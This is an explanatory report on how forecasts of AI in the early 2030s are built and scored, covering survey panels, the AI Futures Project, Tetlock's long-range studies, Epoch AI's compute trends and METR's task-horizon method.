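# Forecasting the early 2030s: methods, forecasters and the limits of confidence

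## What a forecast of the early 2030s contains and who makes them

Forecasts of AI in the early 2030s predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do by then and how that will affect economies, governments and ordinary life. Research nonprofits, economists, survey panels and government offices publish them, and those published in 2026 differed by decades. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that models AI progress, forecast that AI will probably take over AI research during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a large panel of experts in April and May, and the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, at 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

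Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some arises because the two groups answered different questions under different assumptions. Telling these apart requires some specific terms.

### The parts of a usable forecast

A usable forecast includes a checkable event, a date, a probability, and the conditions the forecaster assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains a fairly complete example. The median expert gave a 62% probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The thresholds make the event checkable, although people could still argue over whether AI "drove" a particular disaster. The forecast has no special conditions, so the 62% should already account for everything the expert thinks might happen before then, including new safety laws.

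Many published predictions lack one of these parts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can score that prediction, points out that it comes without a definition. Without one, an enthusiast and a sceptic could look at the same AI systems at the end of 2027 and mark the prediction in opposite ways. The omission is odd because Benaich takes scoring more seriously than most. The report marks the previous year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

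The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defined AGI much more tightly, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists. A vote settles the question, but it also makes the forecast partly about the panelists' future opinions.

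Lifland and colleagues forecast a different event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An outsider would find this hard to check because it depends on what a company would prefer. Their forecast is also conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development.

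Even careful writers on AI use the word "timelines" for forecasts of different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists what they may have in mind: the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect in the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer matter, an open takeover by AI, or the death of everyone. Two people who both answer "2030" may therefore expect the decade to go quite differently.

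### Probabilities, medians and conditions

A probability measures how strongly a forecaster expects something, from 0% to 100%. Someone who gives the harm event described above a 62% chance also gives a 38% chance that it will not happen, so reaching 2050 without it would not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

When the question is "in what year?", a forecaster spreads the probability over many years. Take an invented forecaster who spreads it like this:

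| Year the event happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 20% |
| 2029 | 15% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 4% each year | 53% by 2032, 85% by 2040 |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely, here 2032. A newspaper could accurately report either as "the forecast". Like many AI forecasts, this one peaks a few years out and has a long tail of later dates, a shape that usually puts the median later than the mode.

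The mode of a forecast can be unlikely. When the institute's experts rated on a ten-level scale how much AI will have changed society by 2040, they gave the most weight to level 8, the level of electricity. That level received 35% on average, and the other levels received a combined 65%.

Forecasters revise their medians as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. Confusingly, "median" is also used in the phrase "the median expert", which means the person whose answer falls in the middle when a survey team ranks the answers. Half the panel may hold views far from that person's, and the median alone doesn't show how far.

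An interval gives a range and the probability that the answer lies inside it. The invented forecaster's middle 50% interval runs from 2029 to 2038. The panel's interval for its AGI question runs from 2039 to 2065, with a one-in-four chance of an earlier date and the same chance of a later one.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Measuring this takes many questions with known answers. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can measure calibration on that question directly, and readers have to rely on a forecaster's record on other questions. That record usually comes from questions with short lead times, where lead time is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about.

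A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, all things considered. The experts' figure rose to around 4% if AI progress by 2030 is "rapid", with AI ahead of people at most mental and physical tasks, so quoting the 4% without that condition misrepresents their forecast.

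The panel's 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%) and about 20% by 2039 (80% × 25%). These estimates are rough because the inputs are medians of separate answers, but they imply that the panel's probability of AGI reaches 50% some years after 2050 and is below 20% for the early 2030s.

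Most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 looks like disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Some gap is to be expected, because automating AI research is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk job. But Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. That is a higher bar in raw ability than the panel's AGI, and they gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's requirements on price, commercial release and a majority vote might add a few years. New evidence also came out between the two forecasts, though as late as August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Neither the requirements nor the new evidence comes close to explaining a gap of two decades.

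### Three questions inside "AI in 2032"

Talk about AI in 2032 tends to mix three questions: what AI will be able to do, how far it will spread and with what effects, and how institutions will respond. Karger and colleagues separate nearly the same questions, but their last one is about which policies would be best. A forecaster also needs to know what governments and companies will actually do, which may differ from the best policy.

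AI can gain an ability years before that ability has much practical effect. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the research group Epoch AI expects AI to have changed software engineering dramatically by 2030, but expects few if any of the drugs approved by then to have benefited even from the AI tools available at the time of writing. Programmers can test code in minutes, while a drug has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials no matter how capable the system that proposed it. To keep respondents from confusing ability with effect, Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation or social norms could delay the use of capable systems.

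The effects of AI can also vary independently of how widely it is used. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reworks an earlier set of scenarios to make job losses an uncertainty separate from adoption. AI could be in use everywhere and still mostly help workers with the jobs they have.

Errors about capability carry into everything downstream, and a small calculation shows how. A forecaster's expected growth rate is an average over possible worlds, weighted by how likely each one is:

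expected growth = (chance of rapid progress × growth if rapid) + (chance of slower progress × growth if slower)

Suppose growth would be 4% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it. (All the numbers in this example are invented except the 4%.) A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should expect growth of about 2.5%. If the right chance was 50%, the forecast should have been about 3.2%, so misjudging capability made it about 0.7 percentage points too low, even though the economics was right. If growth with rapid progress would really be 10%, expected growth at even odds rises to about 6.2%, so the mistake about the effects of rapid progress adds another 3 points to the error.

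Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in experts' long-run economic forecasts and traced most of it to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to beliefs about how soon such AI will come. They contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of dispute. If their finding holds, a correct forecast of AI capabilities would still leave much of the economic disagreement unresolved.

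Both kinds of error carry over into the response. Slow and uneven adoption may call for retraining particular groups of workers, while rapid automation across the economy may call for new systems of tax and redistribution, which take far longer to build. A finance ministry that misjudges capabilities can end up with a programme that would have made sense under its forecast but does not fit actual conditions.

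Responses to AI also affect how quickly its capabilities develop. Mowshowitz notes that timelines get longer if AI companies or governments act together to limit the pace of development. Lifland and colleagues therefore state that their forecast assumes no such slowdown. The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. A reader who overlooks either assumption will mistake the result for a prediction that already accounts for everyone's reactions.

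### Who makes the forecasts, and who pays

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, concludes that no real experts on the arrival of AGI exist, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The main groups are these:

- Trend analysts measure past growth and extend it. Epoch AI tracks computing power, spending and test scores. METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI agents, measures the task horizon: the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.
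- Model builders, chiefly the AI Futures Project, write equations for how AI that helps with AI research might speed up further progress.
- Panels collect probabilities from many people. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.
- Economists estimate growth, employment and inequality from historical data, formal models and surveys. Most work at universities, central banks and research institutes.
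- Government foresight units write scenarios, coherent accounts of possible futures that usually come without probabilities.

The last group describes scenarios without estimating their likelihood, so it does not forecast in the full sense. The British office says the likelihood of its five scenarios is outside its scope because policymakers face deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, also assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. These range from a plateau at roughly the level of late 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses people. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

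Funding and employment can affect how far readers trust a forecaster. Epoch AI discloses in *Funders* that it does paid work for companies whose progress it tracks, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that it holds some AI and semiconductor shares. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's study of 2030, which found that growth in computing power will probably continue, a convenient finding for an AI developer. Epoch AI says it considers editorial independence when choosing clients, and the study answers the arguments for a slowdown one by one, so readers can judge its reasoning. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from staff at the leading ones, but it relies on AI companies for access to models and for free usage.

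The AI Futures Project is funded mainly by grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and by one large individual donor. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and another of its researchers founded an AI safety advocacy group. The post with the 2027 forecast also argues for pausing or slowing frontier development, a policy that is easier to justify if timelines are short. However, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is some evidence against a simple bias toward short timelines. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, which weakened the case for urgency.

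Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported several of these forecasting efforts. It recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel under its programme on risks from advanced AI. It also funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, and in October 2026 it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million. The panel's late date for AGI and the economists' modest growth figures give little sign that the donor is paying for alarming forecasts, but it may still influence which questions get asked.

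Company leaders also make forecasts, though they have an incentive to impress customers and investors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. Eighteen months is a short test for claims about 2032, but the result is a reason not to dismiss a forecast because of who made it.

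These groups also share evidence, which is a less visible problem. Lifland and colleagues say a METR report on progress inside the AI company Anthropic was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists forecast scores on METR's benchmark, the British office cites both METR and Epoch AI, and Hobbs and colleagues illustrate their four scenarios with the length of software tasks that AI can complete. When several of these groups agree, it may be because they are reading the same few graphs, and a flaw in METR's measurements would affect all of them.

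## How accurate forecasts ten years ahead have been

When forecasters read the same graphs, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A record of accurate forecasts over similar periods would be stronger evidence, but few people have ever scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for such records to help Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on long-range forecasts when making grants, and concluded that past forecasting exercises offered little to learn from.

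A small amount of better evidence has since come out. It supports moderate confidence in some kinds of claims about 2032 and very little in others.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Optimists and pessimists about long-range forecasting mostly argue from anecdotes, citing old predictions that look prescient or embarrassing. Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found only a few, and they had serious flaws. Scoring old forecasts from scratch seemed like more work than the results would justify, so Muehlhauser paid the team behind one of the more transparent studies to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts. The follow-up was also hard to learn from, partly because the team treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen.

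Vague wording made many old forecasts hard to check. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Another from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Some old forecasts were precise enough to check. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

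Even a precise forecast is hard to judge if it comes without a probability, because nobody can check the forecaster's calibration. Most of the forecasting exercises Muehlhauser examined recorded no confidence level, or used words like "likely", which people interpret as very different probabilities.

A forecaster's accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. A fair test compares forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the current trend or polling educated non-specialists, but the old exercises rarely allow this. Many also had no concrete plan to check the results, so participants had little reason to try hard.

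Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, mostly asked about events one to six months away, but it produced some data on longer lead times. Accuracy here means roughly how often forecasters put more than 50% on the outcome that occurred. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing.

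With a curve that flat, superforecasters' accuracy might decline slowly beyond a year, as Muehlhauser pointed out. But the data stop at about one year, so they don't show whether it does, and the end of 2032 is six years away.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock used to be pessimistic about long-range forecasting. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. But some of the long-range forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project, had not yet come due. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Open Philanthropy helped fund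 the scoring.

The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes. The rest were well-educated generalists. Both groups estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and chose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

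Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing variables to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted outcomes that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They avoided questions that were too hard, such as who will be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. The causes of the changes they asked about, such as an active weapons programme or an old territorial dispute, are also often visible years beforehand.

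The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

| Topic and lead time | Cases that changed | Score from predicting the base rate | Generalists' score | Specialists' score |
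|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base rate is how often a kind of event happens. The base-rate column shows the score a forecaster would have received for giving every country the same probability of change, equal to the frequency that later occurred. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance, so beating this score is an achievement.

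The specialists clearly beat the generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% in cases where it did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put an event above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the generalists, so they were not simply raising the alarm more often.

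Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders. Border specialists gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand the steps to a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a border move. One forecaster's reasoning from 1997 illustrates the advantage in nuclear forecasting. This person thought that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea held its first in 2006.

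Accuracy fell with lead time on both topics, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Part of this comes from the scoring, because it is easy to score well on events that almost never happen, and more things change in 25 years than in 5. Dividing the forecasters' scores by the base-rate score roughly corrects for that. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third of the base-rate error at ten years and half at 25. For borders, it rose from about two thirds at ten years to almost 90% at 25. The border forecasters therefore still had a good deal of their advantage over the base rate at ten years, but had lost most of it by 25. The ten-year results are encouraging for forecasts of 2032, which is less than ten years away.

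The forecasters also made a mistake that is easy to fix. If an event has probability *f* in one period and the risk stays constant, its probability over *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of an event is 10% in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

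This is a small study, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. They attribute whatever foresight they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear result depends on three countries, and Pakistan tested in response to India, so there were arguably only two independent surprises to predict. The topics were also chosen from a much larger set, most of which were probably harder to forecast.

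A good record on ordinary events is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right to dismiss a catastrophe. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear weapons were used, but they would have scored worse if any had been.

### A million questions, mostly closer to home

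In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a far larger test by Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, describes about a million resolved questions from four platforms where people either bet on events or post probabilities. On a betting platform, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Across the collection, events happened about as often as their forecast probabilities implied.

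The crowds' forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Accuracy rose later mainly because people got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not. This distinction matters at long lead times because a forecaster who gives every country a 12% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which countries are more likely to do so.

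The good average also hides errors in particular subjects. The crowds overestimated the probability of events in war, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events in elections. Le (2026) studied 327,000 contracts on two of the same platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that calibration on Kalshi varied systematically with the subject, the time left and the size of trades (*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). On AI, the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament erred in the opposite direction from the crowds on technology, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). It would therefore be rash to lower AI forecasts just because crowds overrate technology in general.

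The main drawback of Gilead's data for forecasting 2032 is their time span. The questions ran from hours to years, and the whole collection covers only a decade, so it contains no forecasts made more than ten years ahead. It is good evidence that crowds can attach sensible probabilities to near events, but only indirect evidence about anything six years away.

### Economic averages over 10 and 25 years

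Economists can test much longer lead times because they have long records of the same quantities. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) used 136 series, each covering roughly 150 years, on variables such as growth in GDP per person, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries.

Lunsford and West imitated a forecaster working in the past. They gave a simple statistical model the first 48 years of data and used it to produce a range for the variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then checked whether the true average fell inside the range, moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. For GDP per person, the first ten-year forecast covered 1919 to 1928, so the test includes the Great Depression and the Second World War.

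Each range was supposed to contain the outcome 68% of the time (a hit rate of 68%). For variables that tend to return to an average, such as GDP growth, a good choice was a model in which each year's value depends partly on the previous year's. Half of that model's hit rates were between 61% and 80% over ten years, and between 53% and 78% over 25 years. Interest rates tend to drift, and the best model for them was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its best guess and widens the range as the lead time grows. Its hit rates were typically between 58% and 77% over ten years and varied more over 25. At 50 years no model was well calibrated.

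A forecaster could get good hit rates just by giving very wide ranges. Lunsford and West checked for this with a measure that penalises wide ranges, and the well-calibrated models still scored relatively well.

These results are encouraging for anyone forecasting economic growth in the early 2030s, but they apply to a narrow task. Growth averaged over ten years is much steadier than growth in any one year, and even a well-calibrated 68% range should miss almost a third of the time. The thousands of forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap heavily and the period from 1919 to 2020 contains only about ten separate decades. The models are based on the assumption that the future will resemble past data. If AI permanently changes how fast economies grow, the historical hit rates will not apply. The ranges are still a useful default, and a forecaster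 who expects growth far outside them should be able to explain what will have changed.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of the future is unpredictable as a matter of logic. The argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
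3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone who can predict a discovery in full has already made it. In AI, for example, anyone who could describe the exact training method behind a breakthrough in 2031 could start using it now. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

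Forecasters may only need to know how fast something will improve, and they don't usually need to know what discoveries will make that happen. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. His prediction stayed roughly right for decades, although nobody in 1975 could have described how a chip from 2005 would work. The trend came from many separate inventions and did not depend on any one of them arriving on time.

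Popper accepted part of this. He allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, but he warned that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. A 1967 forecast quoted by Muehlhauser shows what can go wrong. It predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The figures only make sense for nuclear power, and the Community's six original members ended up with about a quarter of that amount. Growth of nearly 17% a year must have looked plausible when the industry was small, but rising costs and public opposition kept the industry from sustaining it.

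The reply to Popper therefore works best for quantities that depend on many discoveries, as long as the conditions driving those quantities persist. It is much less useful for predicting when a particular breakthrough will happen or what people will do with it.

### Sorting claims about 2032

A rough way to decide how much confidence a claim deserves is to ask what kind of record exists for claims like it.

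Forecasts of slow variables with a base rate deserve the most confidence. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that a country that has never tested a nuclear weapon will test one by the end of 2032. Three countries held a first declared test from 1965 to 2022, or about one every 19 years. That is a risk of about 5% a year, which compounds to about 27% over six years. The forecaster can start with that figure and adjust it for what specialists know about particular countries. The result may well be wrong, but people have made forecasts like this before and beaten the base rate.

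Forecasts that extend steady trends deserve somewhat less confidence. For the total computing power that AI companies will have in 2032, for example, past growth gives a sensible central estimate, and past departures from the trend give some idea of how wide the range should be. The main risk is that the conditions behind the trend change, as they did for nuclear power. The forecaster should therefore identify what keeps the trend going, such as money, electricity and chip production, and ask whether each can support it for six more years.

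Forecasts of events with no precedent, such as the arrival of AI that can take over AI research, deserve the least confidence. There is no base rate for that event, and nobody has a measured record of predicting anything very similar. Some estimates are still better reasoned than others, and 50% is not automatically the right answer. But a probability close to 0% or 100% needs an unusually strong argument, and a range of dates should usually be wide.

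Most of the AI questions people care about are in this last group, including when AGI will arrive, whether AI will take over from human researchers and whether people will lose control of it. Questions about computing power, spending and test scores are mostly about trends. It is easy to move from one kind of question to the other without noticing. For example, someone might argue that AI will automate AI research by 2032 because the length of the tasks it can complete keeps doubling. That conclusion depends on the doubling, which has a record others can check, and on the assumption that completing tasks of a certain length is enough to replace a research team, which has no such record.

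## Extending trends in computing power and AI ability to 2030 and beyond

Trend extrapolation starts with something people have measured for years, such as the computing power that goes into AI models, and assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that matters for AI progress and has a consistent record.
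2. Fit its growth rate. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.
3. Look for limits, such as shortages of money, electricity or data, that could bend the line.
4. Extend the line to the target date, using a range of growth rates.
5. Translate the result into abilities that people care about.

Translating the result takes the most judgement.

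### Computing power, money and electricity

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, goes through all five steps. It begins with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. For the largest models, this has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Five more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by 4⁵, or 1,024, so Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Such a training run would involve about 10²⁹ calculations, which Epoch AI says would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years.

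Someone who extended the trend in training compute from 2020 would have predicted the size of 2024's largest training run fairly accurately. That forecast would have looked four years ahead, and a forecast from 2025 to 2030 looks only one year further.

Compute can grow this fast only if the things it depends on grow too, so Epoch AI extended those trends as well. The chip projection in this table is the growth rate compounded over five years.

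| Quantity | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | About 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Investment in training clusters | 2 to 3 times | About $200 billion for a leading cluster |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Uncertain, with more synthetic data |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times | About 64 times the 2025 level |
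| Power for frontier AI | 2.1 times | Gigawatts for the largest models |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3 times | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Epoch AI then looked for anything that might break these trends before 2030. Developers could run out of public human-written text around 2027, but they can also train on images, video and synthetic data generated by AI systems. Gigawatts of power would be hard to supply at a single site, but developers can bypass the grid with gas generators or with solar farms and batteries, and they already spread some training runs over several data centres. If revenue keeps tripling, it will be large enough by 2030 to justify clusters costing over $100 billion.

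These are reasonable replies, but they depend on each other. Revenue pays for the chips and power, but it grows only if they keep producing better models. If investors lost confidence, several trends would therefore slow at once. Epoch AI lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trends might not continue, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

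Data from 2026 fit the projections fairly well. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, installed capacity will eventually grow as fast, slightly above the projected 2.3-fold a year. But sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so their growth has already slowed a lot. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres lists the largest in operation, Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts for its computers. Growth from that level to several gigawatts by 2030 looks plausible.

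Growth in training compute gets harder to sustain after 2030. A leading training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the installed stock of leading AI chips, which left room for training compute to grow faster than the stock. If training compute grows fourfold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, that share grows about 1.7-fold a year, reaching 40% in 2030 and 100% in 2032. If training compute grows fivefold, the share reaches 100% in 2030. Using the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales instead of the growth in the stock only moves the 100% date to between 2031 and 2033. Well before then, one company would have to outbid almost everyone else for chips, including the businesses that run existing models for customers. Longer training runs would ease the problem, but Epoch AI sees signs that their length has levelled off at about two months.

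Spending growth faces similar limits. If investment keeps growing two- to threefold a year, a $200 billion cluster in 2030 would be followed by one costing $800 billion to $1.8 trillion in 2032. Training compute will therefore probably grow more slowly in the early 2030s than it has since 2010, unless AI is by then earning a sizeable share of the economy's income.

### What the computing power buys

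More compute has generally produced better models, but the correlation is only moderate. On the GPQA benchmark, a fixed set of PhD-level science questions, training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in models' scores.

Epoch AI therefore extended the benchmark scores themselves. Once models begin to improve on a benchmark, further scaling usually brings fairly predictable gains, but while they still score no better than guessing, it is hard to say how much more compute they need to start improving. Epoch AI expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, in 2026; RE-Bench, whose research-engineering problems take people about eight hours, in 2027; and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, in 2027 at the earliest. Progress on FrontierMath was faster than expected, with models reaching 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

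In 2025 Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement so far, though it considered success before 2030 plausible. AI systems were proving such theorems in 2026. A forecaster who relied only on benchmark trends would have left this out, because there was no trend to extend. Epoch AI rightly describes its benchmark forecasts as a minimum.

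Epoch AI is almost certain that by 2030 scientists will have AI assistants at least as useful as the coding assistants programmers had in 2025. It expects AI to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Desk work benefits most because it does not have to wait for laboratory work or clinical trials. AI already improves on traditional weather forecasts from hours to weeks ahead, and the remaining work is on rare events and on getting more sensor data into the models quickly.

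Epoch AI is less sure how much this will raise productivity. Its minimum estimate for desk work is 10% to 20%, based on trials of a coding assistant that began in late 2023. Later evidence is mixed. Of seven studies that Epoch AI cites, six found improvements of 20% to 70%, while the seventh, arguably the most thorough, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%. The forecast therefore combines a thousandfold increase in compute with a productivity estimate based on much weaker tools. Epoch AI acknowledges that the real effect could be larger.

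### How METR measures the task horizon

The task horizon is an attempt to narrow this gap between test scores and work by expressing an AI model's ability in hours of human labour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculates it.

METR wrote 228 software tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. It recruited software engineers to try them, typically making about four attempts per task, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR could not get enough valid times and used an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

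ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the chance that the model completes it, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, which makes the left side zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β were 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

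A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks in METR's collection that take people about five hours, regardless of how long the model takes. This doesn't guarantee that it can do whatever a person does in five hours. METR fits the curves without using release dates and plots the horizons against those dates afterwards, so the exponential growth in its well-known chart was observed rather than assumed.

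METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. A forecaster's post from August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, put it at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to the post, the 2025 figure could reflect a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by progress close to the old rate.

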